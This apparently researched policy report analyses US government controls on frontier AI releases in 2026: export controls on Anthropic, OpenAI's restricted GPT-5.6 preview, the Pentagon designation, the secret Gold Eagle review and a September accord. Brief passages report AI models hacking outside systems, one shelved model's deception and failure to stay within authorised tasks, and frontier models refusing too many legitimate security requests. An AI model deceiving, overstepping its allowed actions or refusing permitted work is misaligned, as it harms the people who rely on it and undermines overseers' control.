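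Trump could also have looked to Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of weaknesses in American information technology. But that order is aimed at foreign products entering the United States, and agencies must decide which countries or persons are adversaries before they act. Treasury also has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter, so officials would have had to write new rules or designate particular targets, which takes longer than sending a letter.

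The Russian sanctions may even weaken Commerce's case, because they show that officials can name cloud services when they want to restrict them. Commerce had not named cloud services in its own regulations, which rest on a different statute with a different definition of what can be controlled.

### Why it is hard to sue

A company that thinks a federal agency has misread the law normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act. A court can then set aside a decision that exceeds the agency's authority, skips a required procedure or lacks a reasonable explanation. Commerce would have had trouble defending the letter on all three grounds. For example, it had departed from its own opinions without explaining why.

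In section 4821 of title 50, Congress provided that export control functions exercised under the 2018 Act "shall not be subject to" most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its requirements for public rulemaking and its chapter on judicial review (U.S. Code's *Title 50*). The section's two exceptions concern proceedings over penalties. They would not have helped Anthropic on 12 June, because the company would first have had to defy the letter and wait for Commerce to penalize it.

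Before the Act, Congress had put a nearly identical exemption in the 1979 export statute, and a study from National Academies Press observed that this was the only major export control law to shield the Commerce Department in this way. The usual justification is that export decisions involve secrets and foreign policy, which judges are badly placed to assess. This reasoning is easier to accept for a shipment of machine tools to one buyer than for a letter that takes a product away from its American customers.

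The regulations allow an appeal within the department (Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 CFR Part 756*), but an appeal was unlikely to succeed because the head of the department had signed the letter.

Two kinds of lawsuit remain. A company can claim that the government violated the Constitution, for example by restricting speech or taking away its business without a fair procedure. It can also ask a court to stop officials who have acted beyond their legal powers, which lawyers call an *ultra vires* claim. Courts set a high bar for ultra vires claims because they would otherwise be an easy way around the limits Congress has placed on judicial review. The challenger usually has to show that officials went clearly outside their statute, not just that the agency misread it.

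In an ordinary case, a judge would decide whether a prompt is an export by choosing the better reading of the definitions. In an *ultra vires* case, Commerce could win with the weaker reading if it was just about tenable. The missing identification under section 4817 might therefore be a stronger ground for a challenge than the meaning of "release", because it concerns a step that Congress required and Commerce apparently skipped. Commerce would answer that section 744.22 was enough without it.

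Anthropic's other dispute with the government shows that ordinary judicial review can make a difference. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" after the company sought to exclude some military uses of Claude. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 26 March a federal judge in California suspended the designation under one of the two statutes. In August the same judge struck down the designation under that statute, finding violations of the First and Fifth Amendments and of the Administrative Procedure Act. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second statute in September (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Government and Anthropic*, 2026).

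So a company can win constitutional claims against the government even when national security is involved. But that first, temporary order took 17 days to obtain, and the export controls lasted only 18. Anthropic chose to negotiate. During the talks, it changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship information, presumably as a step towards serving only Americans. HSF Kramer concluded that cooperation may bring companies faster and better results than litigation. That was sensible advice for a company with a product offline, but following it leaves the government's legal theory untested.

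### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American customer that employs developers who work from Canada, brought the lawsuit. It was building Fable 5 into its software for drafting and managing legal cases. It sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, asked the judge to cancel the directive, and signalled that it would seek an order stopping the government from enforcing it (The Next Web (2026)).

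Because Lutnick's letter was addressed to Anthropic, Legion first had to show that the government had caused its loss. It said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform" (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It also argued that Anthropic had not acted by choice, and had "complied with the government's command under threat of enforcement consequences" (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*). If Anthropic had withdrawn the model for its own reasons, a court could have dismissed the suit and left Legion to pursue Anthropic instead.

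On the merits, Legion claimed that the directive exceeded both the 2018 Act and IEEPA. It argued that using a hosted model is not an export and that no existing classification covers such use. The second argument is weaker because section 744.22 applies to items with no entry on the Commerce Control List. Legion also relied on the exemption for informational materials, but that exemption limits IEEPA, and Lutnick had cited the 2018 Act. The exemption would have mattered mainly if the government had then invoked its emergency powers under IEEPA.

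Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. Legion had dropped the case by the end of July, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process", but the court never ruled on that question.

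Lifting the controls removed most of the reason to continue the lawsuit, though it did not automatically end it. Legion had its model back, and federal courts decide only live disputes. In *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (D.C. Circuit, 2007), an arms exporter challenged a policy of refusing its licence applications. The State Department ended the policy during the appeal, so the judges dismissed the appeal as moot and cancelled the lower court's ruling. The three encryption appeals of the 1990s also lost much of their purpose when officials changed the rules.

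Legion could have replied that courts sometimes keep a case alive when the government has stopped doing something but could easily start again. Commerce had expressly reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement (Cybersecurity News, 2026), and *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Legion's own lawyers at Spencer Fane, described the June settlement as a truce. But Legion, a small company, would have had to pay for a long case against the government over a model it could already use.

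## The limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 companies. Two White House offices had asked OpenAI to hold back the general release, and the company agreed, though no official had ordered it to. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Because there was no order, the dispute is over whether OpenAI was free to refuse rather than over any statute.

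### From the request to the general release

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI showed them to officials for about a month before the launch, and Altman had meetings at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the number to about 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request* cites a Politico report that OpenAI had not originally planned to restrict access at all.

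The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. Neither office regulates software companies. The Information reported that Altman told staff about the request on 24 June.

Altman also spoke to Lutnick that day, and accounts of the conversation differ in tone. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. According to The Information, as summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, Lutnick called after OpenAI had shared its plan for a limited release, and warned the company not to proceed without sign-off from more agencies. It isn't clear whether he meant the limited or the general launch.

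OpenAI said in its launch text, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, that it had limited the preview at the government's request. It said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. OpenAI said it had agreed because the limited preview was the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

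The preview lasted 13 days. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch, and that night the company announced that the models would go on general release on Thursday. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had received a green light from government leaders.

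A White House official disputed this. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the June order, reading its disclaimer broadly as a bar on mandatory licensing. The official was right that the law did not require OpenAI to get permission, but OpenAI waited for it anyway.

### Partners, tests and the standard

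Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". OpenAI's public description was milder. It called the partners a small group "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as if OpenAI had only notified the government.

According to the WIRED article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI executives told reporters that the company sent officials a list of customers and received feedback on it. The executives said they could not share details of how the White House decided. Officials could apparently object to any customer OpenAI proposed.

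The June order anticipated joint selection of this kind, but OpenAI's executives said the framework for it did not yet exist. The company still followed the order's rough sequence, giving access to the government first and then to partners. It also went through a later stage that the order does not include, in which officials decided when the public would get the model.

CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. OpenAI had also run its own tests, including an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, a widely used AI chip. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", a level of cyber capability in the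 company's safety policy.

The government's standard is much harder to establish. A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Yet Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) points out that on 22 June OpenAI had updated another model that rivalled Mythos, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with far less political pushback than Anthropic had met. Capability alone does not explain the request. Officials may have worried more about GPT-5.6 because OpenAI meant it for the general public, while the update was part of its work with cybersecurity companies and researchers. That distinction would be sensible, but officials did not publish it as a rule.

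The grounds for clearing the general release are just as unclear. Altman told CNBC on 9 July that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials, but did not say what the changes were. Another developer could not have learned from his account what its own model would need to pass. Altman said government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and this process was fairly quick.

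### If OpenAI had refused

OpenAI could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. It could also have accepted the tests but declined to submit its customers' names. No official is known to have threatened a specific penalty for either choice.

However, Altman had a recent example to consider. On 12 June, Anthropic had refused a request to withdraw its models, and an export control letter had arrived that afternoon. Lutnick, who signed that letter, was now telling Altman to get more approvals. Like Anthropic, OpenAI would have had trouble separating foreign users from American ones because it serves a mass market. The letter's legal basis was weak, but a similar letter could still have led OpenAI to take its new product offline.

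Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute think tank, objected to this uncertainty. In a blog post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*, he compared export controls to a "Sword of Damocles" over every laboratory and predicted that companies would slow their releases if the government used the controls without explanation.

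The government is also a large customer. In February the Pentagon had used this position against Anthropic, and any developer with federal contracts would have noticed.

### The supply chain designation

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

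According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

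Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Several agencies began cutting off access the same day. The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was much narrower than the post and excluded the company only from contracts involving national security systems.

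Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, and each has its own route to court.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, with no trial court first |
| Early ruling | 26 March: designation suspended | 8 April: suspension refused, but case expedited |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

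Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier because of the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The secretary must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also notify Congress.

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that it could. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the model does not change by itself. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

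Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them. She ruled that this was unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment, and that the Fifth Amendment required giving the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation violated the statute. But she rejected a separate *ultra vires* claim, the kind a company would largely have to rely on to challenge an export control letter.

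The D.C. Circuit was much more willing to accept the Pentagon's judgement. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises the opinion as finding that the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology and had stayed within the statute and the Constitution. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

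Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, but it may not impose Hegseth's wider ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, because Lin found that no statute authorised that ban. After the September ruling, Anthropic said it was considering all its options, including further review.

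A supply chain risk designation would have been a poor fit for a dispute over GPT-5.6, because both statutes protect the government's own systems and neither covers what the public can do with a model. But it could still have cost OpenAI business, since the company had announced its own Pentagon deal in late February and a designation can do harm well before a judge defines its limits. Hegseth's post seemed to threaten Anthropic's business with every military contractor. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that government lawyers later told the court contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon.

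### When a request becomes coercion

US officials may criticise a company, argue with it and ask it to change its plans. But the First Amendment bars them from using threats to make a private party suppress speech that the officials could not lawfully ban themselves. Courts call such threats *informal coercion*.

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from unsuitable reading. The commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend obscenity prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned its stock.

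The commission had no power to punish anyone, and the state argued that the commission was only giving advice. The Supreme Court held that the scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Justice William Brennan wrote that "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats." The Court did not rule out genuine consultation between officials and distributors about what the law requires.

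In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same principle to a financial regulator. Maria Vullo headed New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers. The association, a gun rights group, said that after a school shooting in 2018 she privately told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously allowed the case to proceed. The test is whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts usually consider four things, none of which is decisive:

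1. the official's choice of words and tone
2. whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient
3. whether the recipient took the message as a threat
4. whether the official referred to adverse consequences

The public wording of the request favours the government, because officials "asked" and OpenAI used the same language. Lutnick's reported warning is less favourable, but it comes from anonymous sources and nobody has published his exact words.

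The two White House offices had no power to block a release, which also helps the government, though the commission in *Bantam Books* had no power to punish either. Lutnick, by contrast, runs the department responsible for export controls and had just used them against OpenAI's main rival, so a court would probably give his call more weight than the original request.

OpenAI's own statements would be the government's best evidence on the third factor. According to Fortune (2026), the company called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Altman later described the talks as collaborative. These statements would be awkward to explain in court, but they do not prove that OpenAI felt free to refuse, since a company that fears officials has good reason to speak well of them.

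On the fourth factor, no public evidence shows that anyone mentioned a penalty. But a threat can be implied, and courts consider context. *Vullo* involved an alleged offer of leniency in a private meeting. Here, OpenAI could have pointed to a letter that took a competitor's models offline 12 days before Lutnick's call.

OpenAI might have persuaded a judge to let a case proceed, since it would only have needed a plausible allegation at that stage. To win, it would have needed records or testimony about what officials said. On the public facts, its claim is weaker than the one in *Bantam Books*, where officials mentioned prosecution in the notices.

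All of this assumes that releasing a model is protected speech, which no court has decided. Government lawyers would argue, as they did about encryption, that officials were concerned with what the software does. They could also argue that officials have more freedom to press for a delay when the law allows them to impose one, though that would reopen the argument about export control law. Lin's ruling would help OpenAI if officials punished it for writing that their process was a bad default. That punishment would be unlawful because the criticism is plainly speech, whether or not releasing a model is.

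### Reasons to cooperate willingly

OpenAI may simply have thought that cooperation was worthwhile. It had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so the June letter cannot explain why the talks began. In its launch text, OpenAI said it was phasing the release because Sol was much more capable and because no benchmark captures every way in which people might misuse a model or combine it with other tools. A preview also let the company find out whether its safeguards were blocking too much legitimate work.

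In return for complying, OpenAI had its models on general release within two weeks and could hope to influence the framework that officials were drafting. Altman said he expected the next release to be "much smoother". OpenAI would also have been in a far worse position if it had refused to delay the launch and a dangerous flaw had then turned up.

This reading explains the early talks and the testing well, and it makes some kind of phased release plausible. It explains the customer list less well. OpenAI had not expected to need approval for each customer, agreed to it only after the letter to Anthropic, and said publicly that it disliked the arrangement. Most likely, OpenAI willingly showed officials its models, and accepted their control over who could use them partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. If so, OpenAI was least free to refuse customer approval, which is the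 part of the arrangement that most resembles a licence.

### Why a company that complies seldom sues

OpenAI had little time to sue over GPT-5.6. Anthropic took 17 days to get its first court order against the supply chain designation, and OpenAI's whole preview lasted 13. By the time a judge could have ruled, the model would have been on sale and OpenAI would have had little left to ask for. Damages for lost sales would also have been hard to recover. After *Vullo* returned to the lower courts, the appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

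A request is also harder to challenge than an order. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can normally sue only over a final decision with legal consequences, and government lawyers would argue that a request has none. In support, they could have cited the White House official's statement that no permission was "required or granted."

OpenAI will also need these officials' goodwill for its future models. Anthropic did sue the Pentagon, but by then it had received a formal designation and the government had announced that it would stop doing business with the company. OpenAI faced only a short delay and still had a working relationship with the government to protect.

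In *Bantam Books*, the publishers sued, while the distributor that had received the notices complied. The Court let the publishers sue partly because a distributor that loses a few titles has too little at stake to go to court. The equivalent plaintiff here would be a customer or software company that wanted GPT-5.6 and was not on the list.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) makes such a suit difficult. Social media users alleged that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court held that the users could not sue because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause them further harm. A customer shut out of GPT-5.6 would have had better evidence that the government was responsible, since OpenAI had said publicly that it was acting at the government's request. But the customer could use the model after 9 July, and so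 would have had to prove that officials were likely to make the same request again and that OpenAI would again agree.

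## The unpublished review framework and the September accord

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026. Eight days later, CNBC reported that federal officials were deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before everyone else. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) attributes CNBC's report to two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic had mostly chosen the members of Project Glasswing itself, though officials had sometimes intervened. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. Both companies now needed government approval for their member lists.

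The White House responded that taking part was voluntary. One of its officials had already told Axios that no permission was "required or granted" when GPT-5.6 went on general release. That statement is compatible with CNBC's report, because officials could let the company set the general release date and still choose who got the model before then.

### Gold Eagle and the approval of early users

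Officials made these choices through a programme called Gold Eagle. It appears to be the "AI security clearinghouse" in Trump's June order, which Just Security describes as a voluntary collaboration between AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure on software flaws. Such a clearinghouse collects reports of flaws and passes them to people who can fix them. If a model found a flaw in the software that controls water pumps, for example, the utilities would need to know before an attacker did. The officials in charge would naturally care which organisations had the models that find such flaws, but choosing those organisations is a much larger power than passing on reports.

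Government records later supported CNBC's anonymous sources. On 30 October, in a lawsuit over access to documents, officials listed 28 records, nearly all emails to AI companies, that identified the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives their dates as 25 June to 17 September. Officials had therefore begun clearing partners by 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview and more than a month before they finished the review framework. They were still clearing partners two months after CNBC's report.

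The legal basis for this is thin. Lutnick had withdrawn the export controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, so no licence requirement backed the approval of the Glasswing list in July. Anthropic had promised to cooperate on protocols for future models, and Lutnick had reserved the right to bring the controls back. OpenAI was under no order. Either company could apparently have added a customer without asking, but without knowing how officials would react.

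The partner stage therefore resembles a licence more closely than the review Trump described in June does. A company submits names and officials clear them. As De Mooy (2026) pointed out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, about 100 organisations had access in August, and officials had published no criteria for choosing them. A company can still avoid the partner stage by releasing a model to everyone at once. That is a poor option for a model that is good at hacking, because early access lets defenders patch their systems first.

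### What officials told the companies in August

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline. The seven-page document is dated 31 July. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and on 4 August officials went through the final version with staff from a wider group of companies.

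Officials also told the companies that they would not publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Semafor found that officials were nevertheless planning a public event later in August to promote the framework.

Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mainly from people briefed on the meetings, who told Axios that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. The June order instead based its category of models on a classified threshold for cyber capabilities alone. The reported definition leaves open whether the NSA's threshold still determines which models count.

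The review lasts up to 30 days. During that time the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does. These precautions guard against theft, since a stolen copy of an unreleased model could do the harm the review is supposed to prevent. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, so no single office is responsible for the result.

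Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release. Testing a nearly finished model makes sense because an early version may lack the safeguards that customers will encounter, but it leaves little time to fix any problems the testers find. If they find one, a company that has scheduled its launch for the end of the month must either postpone or release a model that it knows worries the government.

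The reports do not explain what happens on day 31. De Mooy argued that the company should be free to release the model when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. She also wanted every review to end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, such as "proceed" or "proceed with conditions", with a written explanation. Without such rules, officials can delay a release by not finishing the review, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with them will probably wait.

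### The exemption for open-weight models

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported, citing three anonymous sources, that the framework would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. Axios's sources added that, under its terms, the framework should not be read as restricting open models once developers have released them.

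The exemption is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the review. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review of an open-weight model can make a difference only before publication.

In August, open models were less capable than the best closed ones, but that is a reason for a capability threshold rather than an exemption for open models. A threshold would already exclude weak open models, so the exemption matters only for those powerful enough to meet it, which are the ones officials would most want to see before release. Open models also tend to catch up. Some months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a developer might publish the weights of a model equally good at hacking, and by then the only protection would be the patches that defenders had already installed.

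Competition with China is a better defence. A voluntary American review does not cover Moonshot or DeepSeek, so it would slow down American open models while Chinese ones stayed freely available. Open models also help defend against cyberattacks. According to a letter from five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American frontier models refused too many of its requests. Still, a review of up to 30 days would be a fairly small delay for a model that people will be able to run for years.

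Industry may have influenced the decision. Staff from Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, attended the August meetings, and the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Lutnick and Bessent the week before. The timing is suggestive, but it does not show that Huang asked for the exemption or that officials granted it to benefit Nvidia.

The exemption for open-weight models may not last. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials told companies on 4 August they were considering adding these models later. If officials wait until an open model has crossed the threshold, they will be too late for that model.

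### Questions from outside, and the reasons for secrecy

The five senators wrote to Lutnick, Bessent and four other officials on 3 August, the day the White House said the framework was complete. They asked nine questions and wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days. Several bore directly on whether the arrangement was a licence: which legal powers officials would use to restrict a model, who would decide, and how a company could respond with evidence or appeal. The senators also asked about changes officials had told developers to make to their models, including informally and under threat of export controls, and about how the government recorded these demands.

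On 9 September, 28 organisations sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. They included progressive groups such as Public Citizen and conservative or free-market ones such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts of the framework for security or confidentiality. They wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure, partly because Congress was working on its own rules for frontier AI.

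In October, Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress paper on de facto licensing, was still asking basic questions about the framework. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters most to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5 before its launch. If a company may not share a model abroad during the American review, British testers would have to start later or miss the pre-release period.

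Conner had earlier warned that, with secret selection, officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart without outsiders knowing (Center for American Progress). There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but published criteria would make it much easier to detect.

In August, the White House gave few public reasons for keeping the framework secret. People familiar with the meeting told the Daily Signal that officials cited national security and said the document was still evolving. An official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share a document widely just because it was unclassified.

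The government had to be more specific after Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. This law requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who requests them, unless an exemption applies. The group sought the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participants, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It told the court that the matter was urgent, partly because Congress was debating whether to renew legal protections that Gold Eagle depended on, which would expire on 30 September (Protect Democracy).

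The parties reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. Officials then found 30 records totaling 60 pages and refused to release any part of them. Their 30 October letter cited four exemptions.

| Exemption | What it protects | Records it was used for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classified national security information | The framework and the partner emails |
| 3 | Information that another statute keeps secret | The framework and the partner emails |
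| 4 | Confidential business information | The partner emails |
| 5 | Internal deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications | The framework and a draft executive order |

The case for withholding the emails is fairly good. Companies usually treat their customer lists as confidential, and hackers could use the names to identify which organisations had a powerful unreleased model worth stealing. But these reasons justify withholding only the names, not the criteria officials used to choose the organisations.

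The case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, and the letter warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". In August, however, the White House official had spoken as if the framework was unclassified, and officials had shown it to staff from several companies. Officials may have classified it later, which the rules allow in some circumstances, or the company staff may have had security clearances. In either case, officials would still have to show why every sentence of a seven-page document would be dangerous to release.

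For Exemption 3, the government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with agencies. The Act could well cover a company's reports to Gold Eagle, but it fits poorly with rules that officials wrote themselves. Exemption 5 is also a poor fit, because courts generally do not let agencies use it to withhold a policy they have adopted. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that also requested the framework, called such final decisions "textbook public records".

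The record that officials identified on legal authority is a 24 May draft of the executive order, which includes a discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Officials wrote it before the June letter and OpenAI's limited preview, and before they began clearing partners. The four agencies that Protect Democracy sued produced no later record explaining why officials may choose a company's early customers, though a later legal analysis might exist at an agency it did not sue, such as the NSA. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of early November.

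Governments have often kept their testing methods secret while publishing the rules. De Mooy noted that export controls on encryption used public thresholds such as key length, so a company could work out its obligations without knowing how the NSA broke codes. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute similarly thought there might be good reasons to classify the AI benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works.

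### Whether secrecy favours large companies

The coalition argued that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench their position. Stan (2026) made the same argument in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. According to the AI Now Institute, the companies allowed to know the details include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions.

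An unpublished framework could help the companies that have seen it. They can plan a launch around the review, while a newcomer may learn of it only when its model is nearly ready. Three of them also had a chance to shape the draft. A company that has never seen the terms may decide not to volunteer, and Semafor reported that this worried people in the industry. If large customers then came to prefer models that the government had reviewed, that company would lose sales.

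So far, though, the burden has fallen mainly on the largest developers. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for 18 days, and OpenAI had to limit GPT-5.6 for 13. Many companies with less advanced models will probably never need a review, and the open-weight exemption also helps many smaller developers. A White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though that claim is hard to check.

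The first small company to build a closed model above the threshold would be a fair test of the claim. The claim would look much weaker if officials briefed that company promptly and finished its review as quickly as they do for OpenAI, and stronger if the company had to wait while its larger competitors launched.

The advantage of early access may matter more among companies that use AI than among those that develop it, because it lets a company secure its systems before its competitors can. The original Glasswing partners included some of the largest companies in the world, and a small firm has no published standard to cite when it asks to join them. Publishing the criteria would give rejected firms a basis for contesting the decision, though it would not guarantee equal treatment.

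### Launches in the autumn, and a model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by early September, while officials were still emailing companies about cleared partners. The government's index does not name the models involved, so it does not show whether GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 went through the process. It also stops at 17 September, two days after Protect Democracy narrowed its request, so it does not cover Anthropic's Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November.

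In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI said its own stricter safety requirements were slowing releases. It had already applied them in late September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

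This delay was longer than the one the government had obtained for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI imposed it without an official's involvement. The company ran the tests, knew its own standard and could decide what to do about the result. A government review might also miss this kind of problem, because a review built around hacking ability measures what a model can do, and GPT-6.1 Astra's main fault was its tendency to act without permission.

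But a company can also choose not to stop a release. On 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The shelving shows that OpenAI's internal checks can work, but the Times report suggests that they don't always. Nobody outside the company could have appealed against either decision.

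### The accord of 29 September

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies on the same day. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

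1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from getting into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

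The accord is broader than the August framework in some respects. It covers training as well as release, so it could apply to an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which involved models under test. It also deals with alignment, where GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

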